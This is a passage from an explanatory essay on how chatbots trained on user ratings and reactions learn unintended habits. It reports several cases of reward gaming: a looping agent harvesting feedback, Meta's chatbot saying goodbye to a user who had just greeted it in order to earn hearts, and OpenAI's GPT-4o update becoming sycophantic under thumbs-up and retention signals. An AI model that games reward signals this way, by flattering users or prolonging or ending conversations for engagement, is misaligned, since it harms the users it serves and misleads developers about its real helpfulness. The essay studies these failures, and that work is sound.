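A policy trained on the sum is rewarded for continuing as long as the next turn is even slightly pleasant. Developers often make later rewards count for less, which reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. If each turn counts for 95% of the one before, an endless series of turns at +1 still adds up to 20 points. A policy trained on the average would stop after the first turn, even if the user needed all five to get her answer.

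The peak-end score is also highest here if the conversation stops at once. Adding a milder ending after something bad can raise retrospective judgements, as in the cold-water trials, but extending a conversation that started at its best lowers them. So training on closing scores won't necessarily keep people talking longer than training on momentary ratings.

The sum would peak in the right place if the developer subtracted what the user could have gained by doing something else. If that is worth 1.5 points per turn, the corrected total rises for three turns and falls at the fourth. But ratings of the conversation don't measure that value, and it will differ between a user with a free evening and one who is late for work.

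### Changing how people compare

Developers can also leave the reward model unchanged and try to make people's judgements fit it better. Bewley and Lecue saw the peak-end rule as a threat to their summed model, so they showed the two videos side by side, looped them endlessly and set no time limit. They hoped this would "partially mitigate the peak-end effect", but did not test whether it did. The idea is plausible, because duration neglect largely disappeared when people saw profiles of painful episodes side by side, and a rater who can rewatch every part relies less on memory. But this can work only for people who judge a recording, because someone who has lived through two episodes can't replay them.

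Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people's preferences towards a stated model. Their participants compared routes of a vehicle that loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. The researchers tried three interventions and aimed each at either summed reward or regret:

- They displayed the calculated sum or regret of each route during the comparison. People's preferences then matched the intended model closely.
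- They taught people the model beforehand. This also worked well, but when people had to apply their training to a new task, their preferences did not follow one of the models at all. The researchers suspect that the exercise was too tiring.
- They changed only the wording of the question. The effect was significant for some combinations of model and setting and not for others.

The first of these is of little use for most training, because a developer who could calculate the correct sums would not need to learn them from people. A developer with turn-by-turn ratings could show users the total of their own ratings before asking for a closing score, but users would probably repeat the total as their score, and the developer could have trained on the total directly.

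Teaching raters to add up moments is more promising under the welfare-tracking criterion, because it makes the summed formula true of the raters. It would be a mistake under the choice-predictive criterion, because ordinary users haven't had the training and will decide whether to come back based on what they remember. The more successfully the developer corrects her raters, the worse their answers will predict what those users do.

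### Feedback while the agent acts

Robotics already seems to have a way to collect feedback on individual moments instead of whole episodes. In TAMER, by Knox and Stone, and COACH, by MacGlashan and colleagues, a trainer watches an agent and gives it positive or negative feedback as it acts. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) uses related data, in which people mark the good and bad moments of an episode. In one example, a person had asked for a row of yellow fruits, and the learned reward rose when the agent picked up a yellow fruit and fell when it grabbed a red one.

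This feedback comes at the right time for a momentary rating, but it doesn't measure how the trainer feels. A trainer who says "good" to a robot is telling it to carry on, and she may be bored or have a headache while she says it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe earlier studies in which annotators changed their answers when they believed a system would learn from them, and sometimes went against their own judgement to teach it a norm.

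MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) found that feedback of this kind also depends on the agent's current behaviour, so the same action could earn praise or criticism. A trainer may praise a beginner for a clumsy step but scold an expert for it. Adding up her reactions over a month of training would therefore combine judgements made by different standards, and the total could fall simply because she had come to expect more.

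Treating the reactions as rewards can even teach the agent not to finish its task. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for each step towards a door and −0.5 for each step away. An agent that walks back and forth gains half a point per round indefinitely, while one that goes through the door stops gaining reward. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents* avoids this by learning a running score of progress and rewarding only changes in it, so a step back loses as much as the step forward gained. This is a good fix for teaching a task, but the signal then measures progress towards a goal, and its sum over an episode doesn't measure how pleasant the episode was.

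### A learner that overvalues peaks

Even an accurate record of momentary rewards may not be enough. Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (2026), in *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias*, report that a learning program can favour peaks by itself, with no human memory involved. They gave a small neural network two paths of ten steps each and trained it to estimate how much reward each would bring. The steady path pays 2 at every step. The other pays 10 at the third step, 6 at the last and nothing in between. If each step counts for 95% of the one before, the paths are worth

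$$\sum_{k=0}^{9} 2(0.95)^k \approx 16.05 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 10(0.95)^2 + 6(0.95)^9 \approx 12.81.$$

The steady path is clearly better. But under some settings the network valued the path with the peak more highly.

The error depends on eligibility traces, which pass credit for a reward back to earlier steps. A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 controls how far back the credit goes, and the ranking was wrong when $\lambda$ was between about 0.15 and 0.5. Veselý and colleagues attribute this to the network using the same weights for both paths. A reward of 10 is far from the network's prediction, and the traces turn that gap into a sudden change in the shared weights, which can outweigh many small corrections from the steady path. The error disappeared when they switched to RMSprop, a training method that shrinks unusually large updates.

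The paper also suggests that the human peak-end rule may have a similar origin, but one toy problem with 16 hidden units is weak evidence for that. The better path had neither a peak nor a strong ending, so the experiment can't separate the two effects, and the network only estimated values without learning to choose. Training methods that rescale updates, as RMSprop does, are standard for large models, so the finding is still worth a simple test. Before a developer blames users' ratings for a policy that pursues brief high points, she can give the same learner two invented episodes with known total rewards and check that it ranks them correctly.

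### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have directly tested this reasoning about what policies would learn from momentary and retrospective ratings. A direct test would train two copies of the same agent, one on people's summed momentary ratings and the other on their retrospective judgements of the same episodes, and compare the resulting policies.

The closest comparison of feedback types is *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, in which Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated people giving six kinds of feedback on ten tasks, including ratings from 1 to 10 and comparisons of two clips. Feedback on groups of similar single steps generally produced the best policies, which suggests that information about individual moments is useful to a learner. But Metz and colleagues derived all six kinds from the same rewards, so their simulated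 raters had no memories that could differ from their experience.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) used real people's ratings of clips from a fixed collection. The researchers trained five reward models on each participant's ratings and a separate agent on each model. People often gave different ratings to clips that had earned similar amounts of the task's own reward, so they evidently responded to something that this reward left out. But they rated whole clips, and without ratings from within each clip, there is no way to tell whether a peak or an ending was responsible.

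A proper test would need episodes of varying length that people live through themselves, because judging short clips of a robot relies too little on memory. It would also need separate groups for moment-by-moment and final ratings, since reporting pain moment by moment changed people's final judgements in Ariely's vice experiment.

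## Rating a conversation turn by turn or as a whole

People who evaluate chatbots and voice assistants often collect a rating for each turn and another for the whole conversation. They mostly want to know which kind of rating reveals a weak system sooner, but the same data can show whether people form an overall judgment of a conversation the way they do of a painful procedure or a film. The comparison is loose because most turn ratings measure the quality of the assistant's reply rather than how the user feels, and many come from people who only read the conversation afterwards.

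### What the last turn contributes

Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, hired crowdworkers to read 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and to judge the recommender as if it were an automated system. Five workers read each conversation. They first graded three of the recommender's replies on how relevant and interesting they were, then rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5 on a new page, where they could not return to their earlier answers.

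The film-seeker accepting a suggestion in the final turn affected the overall rating more than success in earlier turns did, though Siro and colleagues don't report how much more. The workers also seemed fairly tolerant of delay. They judged that a little over half of the conversations failed to produce a suitable suggestion within the first three exchanges, yet 64% of those still counted as satisfactory. Some said the extra turns didn't matter as long as the seeker got a film in the end.

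This looks like the peak-end rule with some duration neglect, but a more sensible explanation is that the last turn of a successful search contains its result. Someone who leaves with a good film has something to watch that evening, whereas the students in the cold-water experiment took nothing away from their last 30 seconds. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to compare conversations in which the seeker gets a film early with ones in which the seeker gets the same film late.

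Small talk is a better test because it isn't meant to produce a result. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), paid workers each played an assigned character and exchanged six messages with one of four chatbots. After every reply they marked whether it was engaging, human-like or interesting, and at the end they scored the chatbot from 1 to 5 on the same qualities. When the researchers used the turn ratings to predict the final scores, later turns generally had larger coefficients, which they call a "possible recency bias".

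These workers rated the replies during the conversation, so their ratings are closer to momentary ones than ratings made by people reading a transcript. But the first turns were mostly greetings, which give a rater little to judge. A late reply can also repeat or contradict earlier ones, and a worker who marks it down for that is partly judging the earlier replies. Some of the extra weight on late turns may therefore be reasonable.

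A third study found the opposite pattern. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2024), 51 university students and staff brought their own questions to 25 people who imitated a search assistant and looked up the answers online. After each of the 1,131 conversations, the user rated every turn from 0 to 4 and then the conversation as a whole. Chu and colleagues took pairs of conversations by the same user, one satisfactory and one not, and tried to tell them apart from the turn ratings. The plain average of the turn ratings identified the satisfactory one 86.6% of the time. Weighting the turns by position raised this to 87.8%, and the weights that worked best favoured the early turns.

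A gain of about one percentage point suggests that position mattered little here. The average may have done so well because users rated every turn immediately before they rated the whole conversation. Chu and colleagues suspect that this led users to consult their turn ratings, an effect like the one Ariely found with the vice. The conversations also averaged only about three assistant replies, so the ending had little room to differ from the rest.

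Whether a turn fails may matter more to a user's overall rating than where the turn comes in the conversation. In *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations*, Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues (2020) studied 3,129 conversations with Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. Experts rated the turns and the users rated the whole conversations. The researchers suspected that users don't count every success and failure equally, so they trained a neural network that learns a weight for each turn while it predicts the user's overall rating.

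In the main example, someone asks about a film and then tries to find a cinema showing it. The network put more weight on the failed turns than on the successful ones, wherever they came in the conversation. But the weights ranged only from 0.073 to 0.090 across 12 turns, and the extra weight on failures lowered the average of the network's turn ratings only from 2.65 to 2.54. The full network predicted users' ratings better than an earlier model that used plain averages (a correlation of 0.70 against 0.63), but the two models differed in several other ways, so the unequal weights may explain little of the improvement.

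Dialogue studies thus support the peak-end rule much less strongly than pain experiments do. To know what closing scores reward, a developer would have to estimate how much each turn counts toward them, using her own users' conversations. She should do this separately for people with a task to finish and people who came to chat, because a strong last turn means something different in each case.

### Whose judgement the ratings record

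Experts rated the Alexa turns because asking users after every reply is intrusive. Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas (2019) had found a year earlier, in *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, that substituting outside raters for users works well for some questions and badly for others. Eight people used Alexa to carry out 30 set tasks. For half of the tasks, they rated each response by itself. For the other half, they rated the interaction so far after each turn. Outside annotators then rated the same turns in the same two ways.

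The annotators' ratings correlated 0.76 with the users' own for single responses, but only 0.32 for the interaction so far. The annotators also agreed with one another far less about the interaction so far (0.20) than about single responses (0.94). Judging how annoyed someone else should be after two failures and a success is much harder than hearing whether Alexa cancelled the right appointment. The annotators also had to decide where one task ended and the next began, and their poor agreement about that probably accounts for some of the gap.

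Chu and colleagues made a similar comparison for whole sessions. Groups of three outsiders read a sample of the search conversations, tried to put themselves in the user's place, and rated the turns and then the whole session. The first three rows below use their original ratings, and the last row uses the ratings after a senior annotator settled their disagreements.

| Outsiders and users | Single turns | Whole conversations |
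|---|---|---|
| Gave the same grade, on five grades | 39% | 33% |
| Gave the same grade, with the top two grades merged | 68% | 62% |
| Put two items in the same order, with the top two grades merged | 81% | 75% |
| Put two items in the same order, after the senior annotator's decisions | 72% | 75% |

Outsiders matched users better on single turns in most of these comparisons, but the advantage was modest and reversed in the last row. The advantage was larger in the Alexa data, which came from only eight users. Together, these results make it fairly likely that a single reply is easier to judge on someone else's behalf than a whole conversation.

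In 33 conversations, users and outsiders differed by at least two grades, and in 29 of these the user gave the lower grade. Eight users complained that the replies were too short to be useful, three that they were too long, and two that the assistant had been too slow to answer. A developer who follows the welfare-tracking criterion wants to measure this kind of tedium, but hired readers will tend to miss it because they read the transcript without having to wait for the replies.

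People reading a finished conversation can also miss replies that make no sense. In the same study, Smith and colleagues compared a chatbot trained on dialogue with one trained only on Reddit posts. Workers who were chatting chose between the two chatbots' replies at every turn, and after the first turn the dialogue-trained one won more turns in 93% of conversations. When workers instead read pairs of finished conversations and said whom they would rather talk to, they preferred it 70% of the time. When asked which speaker sounded more human, the readers chose it only 54% of the time, while the people chatting again favoured it in 93% of conversations. Smith and colleagues think that a nonsensical reply is obvious to the person receiving it and easier to overlook in a transcript.

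When a developer hires annotators to rate each turn and asks users to score the whole conversation at the end, the two signals differ in both who gives the rating and when. If they disagree, she can't tell whether the users misremembered their experience or the annotators never shared it. To separate these explanations, she needs users to give both kinds of rating.

Users' overall ratings can also help predict their choices, even though annotators are more consistent. Bodigutla and colleagues treat the users' ratings as the noisier signal, and their 2020 network learned to give them somewhat less influence. In their example, a user asks for a restaurant table, never gets one, and still gives the conversation a 4, while the network predicted 2.3. The 2.3 is surely the better measure of whether the assistant did its job. But if that user happily comes back the next day, a developer trying to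 predict people's choices has lost useful information by treating the 4 as noise.

Annotators' turn ratings can still help predict how users will rate a whole conversation. In the 2019 study, ten users gave 1,042 overall ratings. The researchers trained a model to predict annotators' turn ratings, then used the average of its predictions as an extra input when classifying conversations as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. This raised accuracy from 68% to 79%.

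### Turn ratings from the original users

In a newer collection, users again rated the turns themselves. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,833 conversations in which 115 Chinese speakers planned recipes, gifts, trips or courses of study with an AI assistant. The participants followed their own needs and preferences within each task and rated 8,060 of the assistant's turns from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.23, and 84% of turns received a 4 or a 5.

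The right people gave these ratings, but they gave them in a questionnaire after each conversation, when they already knew how it had turned out. Someone who ended up with a good travel plan may have forgiven a clumsy question at the start. The scale also measures usefulness. A 2 means that the reply is not enough to base a decision on, and a 5 means that the user can't think of a better one. A user could give a reply a 5 while feeling bored or anxious.

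Participants answered questions about each conversation's memory, detail, practicality and diversity, but Wang and colleagues report no overall satisfaction score, so their data can't be used to work out how the same users would have combined the turns into an overall judgment. The data would have been far more useful to a developer comparing the two criteria if a random half of the participants had also rated their overall satisfaction before rating any turn.

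### When a language model does the rating

Collecting new user ratings for every version of an assistant is expensive, so developers increasingly use another language model as the judge. Wang and colleagues tested this approach on single turns, using Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model. The judge's scores correlated with the users' own at between 0.13 and 0.21 when its input was only the conversation and general instructions about quality. Adding a summary of how the same user had rated earlier conversations on other kinds of task raised the correlation to 0.36.

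Much of that improvement may come from learning how each person uses the scale. A far simpler method copied the user's score for the most similar earlier turn and reached 0.33 without judging the new reply. The memory-based judge was much better than this method at identifying turns that left users dissatisfied. Larger models also did somewhat better, and GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.42 on a smaller group of 20 users. Wang and colleagues present the judge as a way to screen models before a study with people, and correlations of this size seem to support little more than that.

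An AI judge that reads whole conversations might prefer good endings too. In a small, informal experiment from September 2026, the language model Llama-3.1-70B summarised some meeting notes, and a user then scolded it for eight turns. Four more turns followed, in one of six versions that ranged from an apology with praise to continued scolding. After every turn, the model rated how it was doing from 1 to 7. It later read complete conversations in pairs and chose which had been "better to go through".

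The last four turns strongly affected these choices. On a preference score from 0 to 1, conversations ending in apology and praise reached 0.999, and those ending in more scolding reached 0.082. This gap is unsurprising by itself, because four pleasant turns also raise the total. A better test compared the apology version with a rearranged copy that contained the same turns but ended with the scolding. In two of the three scolding styles, the rearranged copy had the higher sum of turn ratings (52.8 against 48.4 in one style), but the model still chose the conversation that ended well.

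The last rating did not reliably explain the choices either. In one case, the experimenter compared the original nine-turn conversation with a version that added four turns of sharp complaints about the model's work. The longer version ended with a lower rating (1.29 versus 1.85), yet the model chose it with probability 0.82.

The results call for considerable caution. The experimenter presented each pair twice with the labels swapped, and the model kept the same preference in only 55 of 84 comparisons. In the other 29, its choice depended on the label or the order. All of the conversations came from one writing task, and nobody knows whether a model's report of how it is doing describes any real state.

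The experiment also concerned the model's reports about itself, so applying its results to a judge of users' conversations is an inference. That inference has some support, because the model gave the same answer when the experimenter reworded the question to ask about the user's experience or the assistant's performance, in all 31 comparisons that were stable under every wording. Some attention to a conversation's ending is also justified, since a user's closing thanks are evidence that it went well.

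The rearranged conversations show that a judgement can differ from the sum of its parts even when nothing has been forgotten, because the model had access to every turn when it chose. Giving an AI judge the complete transcript therefore doesn't guarantee that it will weigh the middle fairly, and a reward model trained on its choices could give a policy the same incentive to polish endings that human retrospective judgements would. A developer can check for this with little effort by showing the judge pairs of conversations with the same turns in a different order, where the order still makes sense, and swapping the labels each time.

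Her choice of judge may also determine which kind of ending the policy learns to produce. The experimenter varied the user's last messages and the assistant's last replies separately. Llama-3.1-70B's average preference moved by 0.80 as the user's messages changed from scolding to praise, but by only 0.30 as the assistant's replies changed. For Gemma-4-31B, another language model, the figures were 0.15 and 0.73. If the two models judged users' conversations as they judged these, training on Llama's choices would mainly reward a policy for getting the user to say something kind before leaving, while training on Gemma's would reward it for what it delivered in its last replies.

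## Meta's chatbot trained on love reactions

Users often react to a chatbot's messages unprompted, and a developer can collect these reactions from everyone at almost no cost. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's assistant, Meta AI, by rewarding replies that were likely to get a "love reaction", a heart that users attach by pressing and holding a message. They hoped hearts would reflect what users want better than the judgements of paid annotators, who follow written guidelines.

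### Choosing the signal that predicted return

Han and colleagues admit that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes". They wanted one that was plentiful, easy to read as good or bad, and connected to long-term satisfaction. To check the connection to satisfaction, they calculated the share of messages that each new user gave a heart, a thumbs up or a thumbs down on their first day with Meta AI, then looked at whether the same people were still active 8 to 14 days later. Their regression controlled for how much each person used the chatbot on the first day, including to make images.

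| First-day reaction | Odds ratio for staying, per 10-point rise in its share | What an even chance of staying becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | 1.08 | 51.9% |
| Thumbs up | 1.05 | 51.2% |
| Thumbs down | 0.93 | 48.2% |

The last column shows what each ratio means for someone who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of staying. The team chose hearts because they had the strongest link to staying. This choice applies the choice-predictive criterion, with return as the choice being predicted. The candidates did not include a rating of the whole conversation, although the holiday and film studies suggest that remembered ratings would have been strong alternatives.

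The links are weak, and ten percentage points is a very large rise for a reaction that only about 0.1% of messages receive. For a user who got ten replies on the first day, that rise means one more heart. All three ratios are statistically significant, but Han and colleagues give no margins of error, so the small advantage of hearts over thumbs up could be due to chance.

A bigger problem is that the regression, like the spring-break study, compares different people. Someone who sends hearts on the first day may just like chatbots more and might have stayed anyway, so the developer can't learn from the regression whether a chatbot that got more hearts would bring the same person back.

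### From hearts to a policy

The team collected a million replies from real conversations and labelled each one 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it hadn't. Because hearts are rare, they oversampled the replies with hearts until these made up a tenth of the data. A zero is hard to interpret, because a reply also gets a zero when it delights a user who never uses emojis.

They then trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart, based on the reply and up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. They used the same yes-or-no loss that *CharacterFlywheel* later used. On newer conversations, the model scored a reply with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time.

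The reward model was even better at comparing whole chatbots. Han and colleagues had ten versions of Meta's chat model answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the reward model's scores for each version. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of love reactions when real users talked to the versions. The team recommends using the score, together with other checks, to stop bad versions from being released. But none of the ten versions had been trained to earn love reactions, so the correlation is little evidence of how well the score would work on a model trained to raise it.

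To train such a policy, they started from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. For each prompt, the policy generated four replies, the reward model scored them, and training made replies like the highest-scoring one more probable. Two other reward models, both trained on annotators' comparisons, scored helpfulness and safety. Every version used a weight of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

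Each of the three reward models had its own set of prompts, so during training on the love-reaction prompts, no helpfulness score penalized a charming but useless reply. Only training on the other prompts discouraged the policy from becoming less helpful in general.

### More hearts and more goodbyes

Han and colleagues assigned users at random to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

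| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The 28% gain is far too large to be due to chance. The 9.7% gain is only just significant (p ≈ 0.03). The calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one enthusiastic user can give many hearts, so the uncertainty is probably greater than it suggests.

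The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, though its replies stayed about the same length. It also tended to end conversations. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. When one user greeted the chatbot, it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish several times, the version with the highest weight said goodbye after every message.

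The goodbyes were also an inefficient way to get hearts. The share of replies with "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, or about 20,800 more replies per million. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. If that had held for the added goodbyes, they would have accounted for roughly 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the gain presumably came from the warmer tone.

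It is also unclear whether the increase in hearts led more people to return. The live test assigned users to versions at random, so it could have measured this, but Han and colleagues report no return rates for the three groups. They chose hearts partly because users who gave them tended to stay, but they measured success by hearts. They seem to suspect that needless goodbyes would reduce long-term use. They mention return as a signal to explore in future, but warn that such long-term behaviour is much harder to model.

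### Why the policy learned to say goodbye

Users often give a heart as they close a conversation. Suppose someone gets a good recipe from the chatbot and thanks it. It replies "Bye, enjoy your dinner!" and she taps the heart. She was pleased with the recipe, and she said goodbye and left a heart because she was finished. The heart went to the chatbot's farewell only because that was the message on the screen.

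Some invented numbers show how misleading this can be. Suppose that the last reply of a successful chat gets a heart 1% of the time, whether or not it contains a farewell, and that any other reply gets one 0.05% of the time. If half of all farewells come at the end of successful chats, but only one in twenty of the other replies do, the averages are

$$\text{farewells: } 0.5(1\%) + 0.5(0.05\%) \approx 0.53\%, \qquad \text{others: } 0.05(1\%) + 0.95(0.05\%) \approx 0.10\%.$$

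Farewells are five times as likely to get a heart, but adding a farewell to a reply would not improve it. This kind of over-optimization starts with a real correlation in the data.

The reward model's input included the earlier conversation, so it could have learned that users react to a farewell with a heart only when they are leaving. But earlier versions of the chatbot presumably very rarely said goodbye to people who had just said hello, so the model had few examples of how users react to that. It seems to have given these farewells high scores because farewells scored well in other contexts.

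Han and colleagues knew it might be hard to tell which part of a conversation had earned a reaction. In an early experiment, they used a public dataset in which people had compared two replies to the same prompt. They kept one reply from each pair at random and labelled it 1 if people had preferred it and 0 if they hadn't. A reward model trained on these single replies was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on the pairs.

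This is encouraging about learning from yes-or-no labels, but the experiment removed the problem that later caused the goodbyes. Each pair had one winning and one losing reply, and the experiment kept one at random, so a reply to a parting "thanks" was no more likely to be labeled 1 than a reply to "hello". With hearts, the situation predicts the label before the chatbot writes anything.

A developer could check for this mistake by taking replies from similar points in conversations, adding a farewell to a random half of them, and comparing how many hearts each half receives. She could also ask users to choose between two replies to the same message, which keeps the rest of the conversation fixed.

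The goodbyes could have appeared simply because people left their hearts near the end of a chat, even if every user remembered the conversation perfectly and weighed each minute equally. The result resembles the peak-end rule in that an ending received too much credit, but each heart was a reaction to one message, and nobody in this study rated a whole chat.

The two problems would also push a policy in different directions. If a developer trains on scores that users give at the end of a conversation, and users judge the conversation by its peak and end, the policy is rewarded for improving the last message. Users give love reactions to single messages, so a policy trained on those reactions is rewarded for making any message resemble a last one, which is why Meta's chatbot ended conversations that had barely begun.

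### Losses in helpfulness and a proposed constraint

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% with the lower weight on hearts and 16% with the higher one. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero, so the differences between scores are more meaningful. Under the comparison formula from Christiano's work, a gap of 0.25 implies that annotators would prefer the original chatbot's reply about 56% of the time, and a gap of 0.07 implies 52%. These are fairly small losses on average, though an average can hide a few useless replies, such as saying goodbye to someone who has just arrived.

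Among the ten most common uses, hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. It also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom send a heart after a refusal.

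A warmer tone may make the time feel better for someone who wants company. The study has no reports from users on how the conversation was going, so it can't show whether it did. One of its examples gives some reason for doubt. When a user said that their day was going badly, the original chatbot asked what was on their mind. The reply with the higher heart score instead said that tough times are temporary and offered a list of resources. Some unhappy people would welcome that, but others would feel that the chatbot was trying to get rid of them.

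Han and colleagues propose a different way of combining the scores. Instead of mixing hearts and helpfulness by weight, a developer would maximise hearts only among replies that are helpful enough:

$$\max_y \ \text{love}(x,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{help}(x,y) \ge \tau,$$

where $x$ is the conversation, $y$ the reply and $\tau$ the minimum helpfulness score. A goodbye to someone who is leaving would pass, and a goodbye to someone who says hello should fail. This would bring a check on helpfulness into the prompts where the policy had been learning from hearts alone.

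They left the idea for future work. It would probably remove the most absurd goodbyes but do less about subtler habits. If annotators don't mind replies without follow-up questions, the policy could keep leaving them out. The reward model would also still predict more hearts for replies with farewells, so the policy would add farewells wherever the minimum allowed it.

### Meta's later use of reactions

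In 2026, the *CharacterFlywheel* team, which works on Meta's AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, reported that models of users' reactions were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. The team had found the same problem with thumbs up, which users typically give at the end of a conversation, when "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. Users also tended to ignore an early clarifying question and reward the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs-up ratings favoured a wordy answer over a question. This may partly explain why Han and colleagues' chatbot began asking fewer questions.

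The team had also tried predicting hearts, but kept only the predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs up and whether she would continue the conversation within ten minutes. They used these to help choose example replies for the chatbot to imitate, and relied mainly on trained annotators' preferences for reinforcement learning. Predicting whether the user continues should counteract needless goodbyes, since people are less likely to write back after one. But it also favours replies that keep people talking whether or not they have anything left to gain.

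This changed how Meta's developers pursued engagement, which remained their goal. They judged each new version by a week-long live test with two measures. "Breadth" is the average share of periods in the week in which a user engaged at all, so it largely measures how often users return. "Depth" is the amount of engagement among those who did engage. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved on the one before, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

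The exception was the twelfth version, which scored well with some reward models but did not increase engagement. Reward models trained on user traffic rated it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, an unusually high figure, while models trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning, which helps them catch a reward model that predicts engagement badly but not cases where people return to something that isn't good for them.

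### OpenAI's update and the test of return

OpenAI also added users' reactions, thumbs up and thumbs down, to the training of its April 2025 GPT-4o update, which turned out to be sycophantic. It had tested the update beforehand with a small number of users, whose ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use suggested that they liked it. Other evaluations also looked good, but none of those OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy.

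Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI had to weigh their impression against the favourable numbers. It released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". Two days after the release, it changed the model's instructions to limit the flattery, and it later withdrew the update. The company promised to block future releases over problems of this kind even when live tests look good.

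Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. According to four employees, users in the live test preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that this version was too eager to keep the conversation going and to praise the user.

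If the employees are right, the update passed a stronger form of the test that Han and colleagues had used to choose hearts, because a live test compares versions of the chatbot rather than different sorts of people. A developer who screened out bad signals by checking whether users returned would have accepted this one.

This evidence is limited for two reasons. Meta's test lasted about a week, so it can't show whether people would have tired of the flattery after a month. And the OpenAI users who complained most loudly after the release may not have been typical. The people in the test may have liked the update as much as the results indicated.

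OpenAI's mistake therefore seems to differ from Meta's. Few people want a chatbot that says goodbye when they say hello, and better data about what earns a heart would have corrected Meta's reward model. Flattery, however, probably did lead users to give a thumbs up. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* that OpenAI trained GPT-4o heavily on users' choices between two answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Because both answers continue the same conversation, these comparisons avoid the confusion over endings, but they can't help if users prefer the answer that flatters them. Some staff had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them for later updates because GPT-4o was so popular.

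User retention can also shape a chatbot that nobody has trained on it. OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the April update, kept a handful that did well on intelligence and safety, and compared those in live tests. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* likens this to a step of reinforcement learning, since the company adopts a change if it improves retention and otherwise discards it. The comparison is apt, although choosing among a few versions applies much weaker selection pressure than the roughly 10,000 training steps in Meta's experiment. The effect could still build up over years of updates if the company regularly picks the version that brings the most people back.

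### What OpenAI has said since

By August 2025, OpenAI had changed how it used feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". It had also begun to suggest breaks during long sessions. Its two measures of success were whether users did what they came for and whether they returned. The first could have counted against the April update if flattered users left with bad advice, but OpenAI did not explain how it would measure this. The second is much easier to measure, and according to employees, the April update had done well on it.

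The company also offered a test that doesn't depend on users' behaviour, which is whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. This is closer to the testers' impression, which OpenAI had overruled in April. The test is vague and relies on the judgement of people outside the conversation, but it can at least give a different result from the count of returning users.

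The same month, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less likely to validate whatever users said. Some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, chief executive Sam Altman called for "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*.

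OpenAI has also given people more direct control over style. Fortune (2026) reports that the company took account of users' fondness for GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users can now choose a style such as "friendly" and adjust the warmth. A setting is better evidence of what someone wants than a thumbs up after a compliment, because they see the alternatives and choose before any particular answer has pleased them. But someone who asks for warmth may not want to hear that a bad business plan is brilliant.

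OpenAI's leaders told investors in 2026 that ChatGPT's growth had recovered because these two updates gave it a warmer personality and made it better at work tasks, according to The Information. Since both changed at once, it is unclear from the recovery how much warmth contributed. The number of weekly users could also rise even if people didn't enjoy the conversations they came back for.

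## Rating advice before and after its outcome is known

A developer can look beyond users' immediate reactions to advice by asking them to judge it again after they have acted on it. Kaiqu Liang and four colleagues tested this idea in *RLHS* by training some chatbots on judgements given at the end of a conversation and others on judgements given once its consequences were known.

### Why bad advice can earn a good rating

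A shopper who has just asked a chatbot which television to buy can only predict how its advice will turn out, and she bases that prediction mostly on what the chatbot told her.

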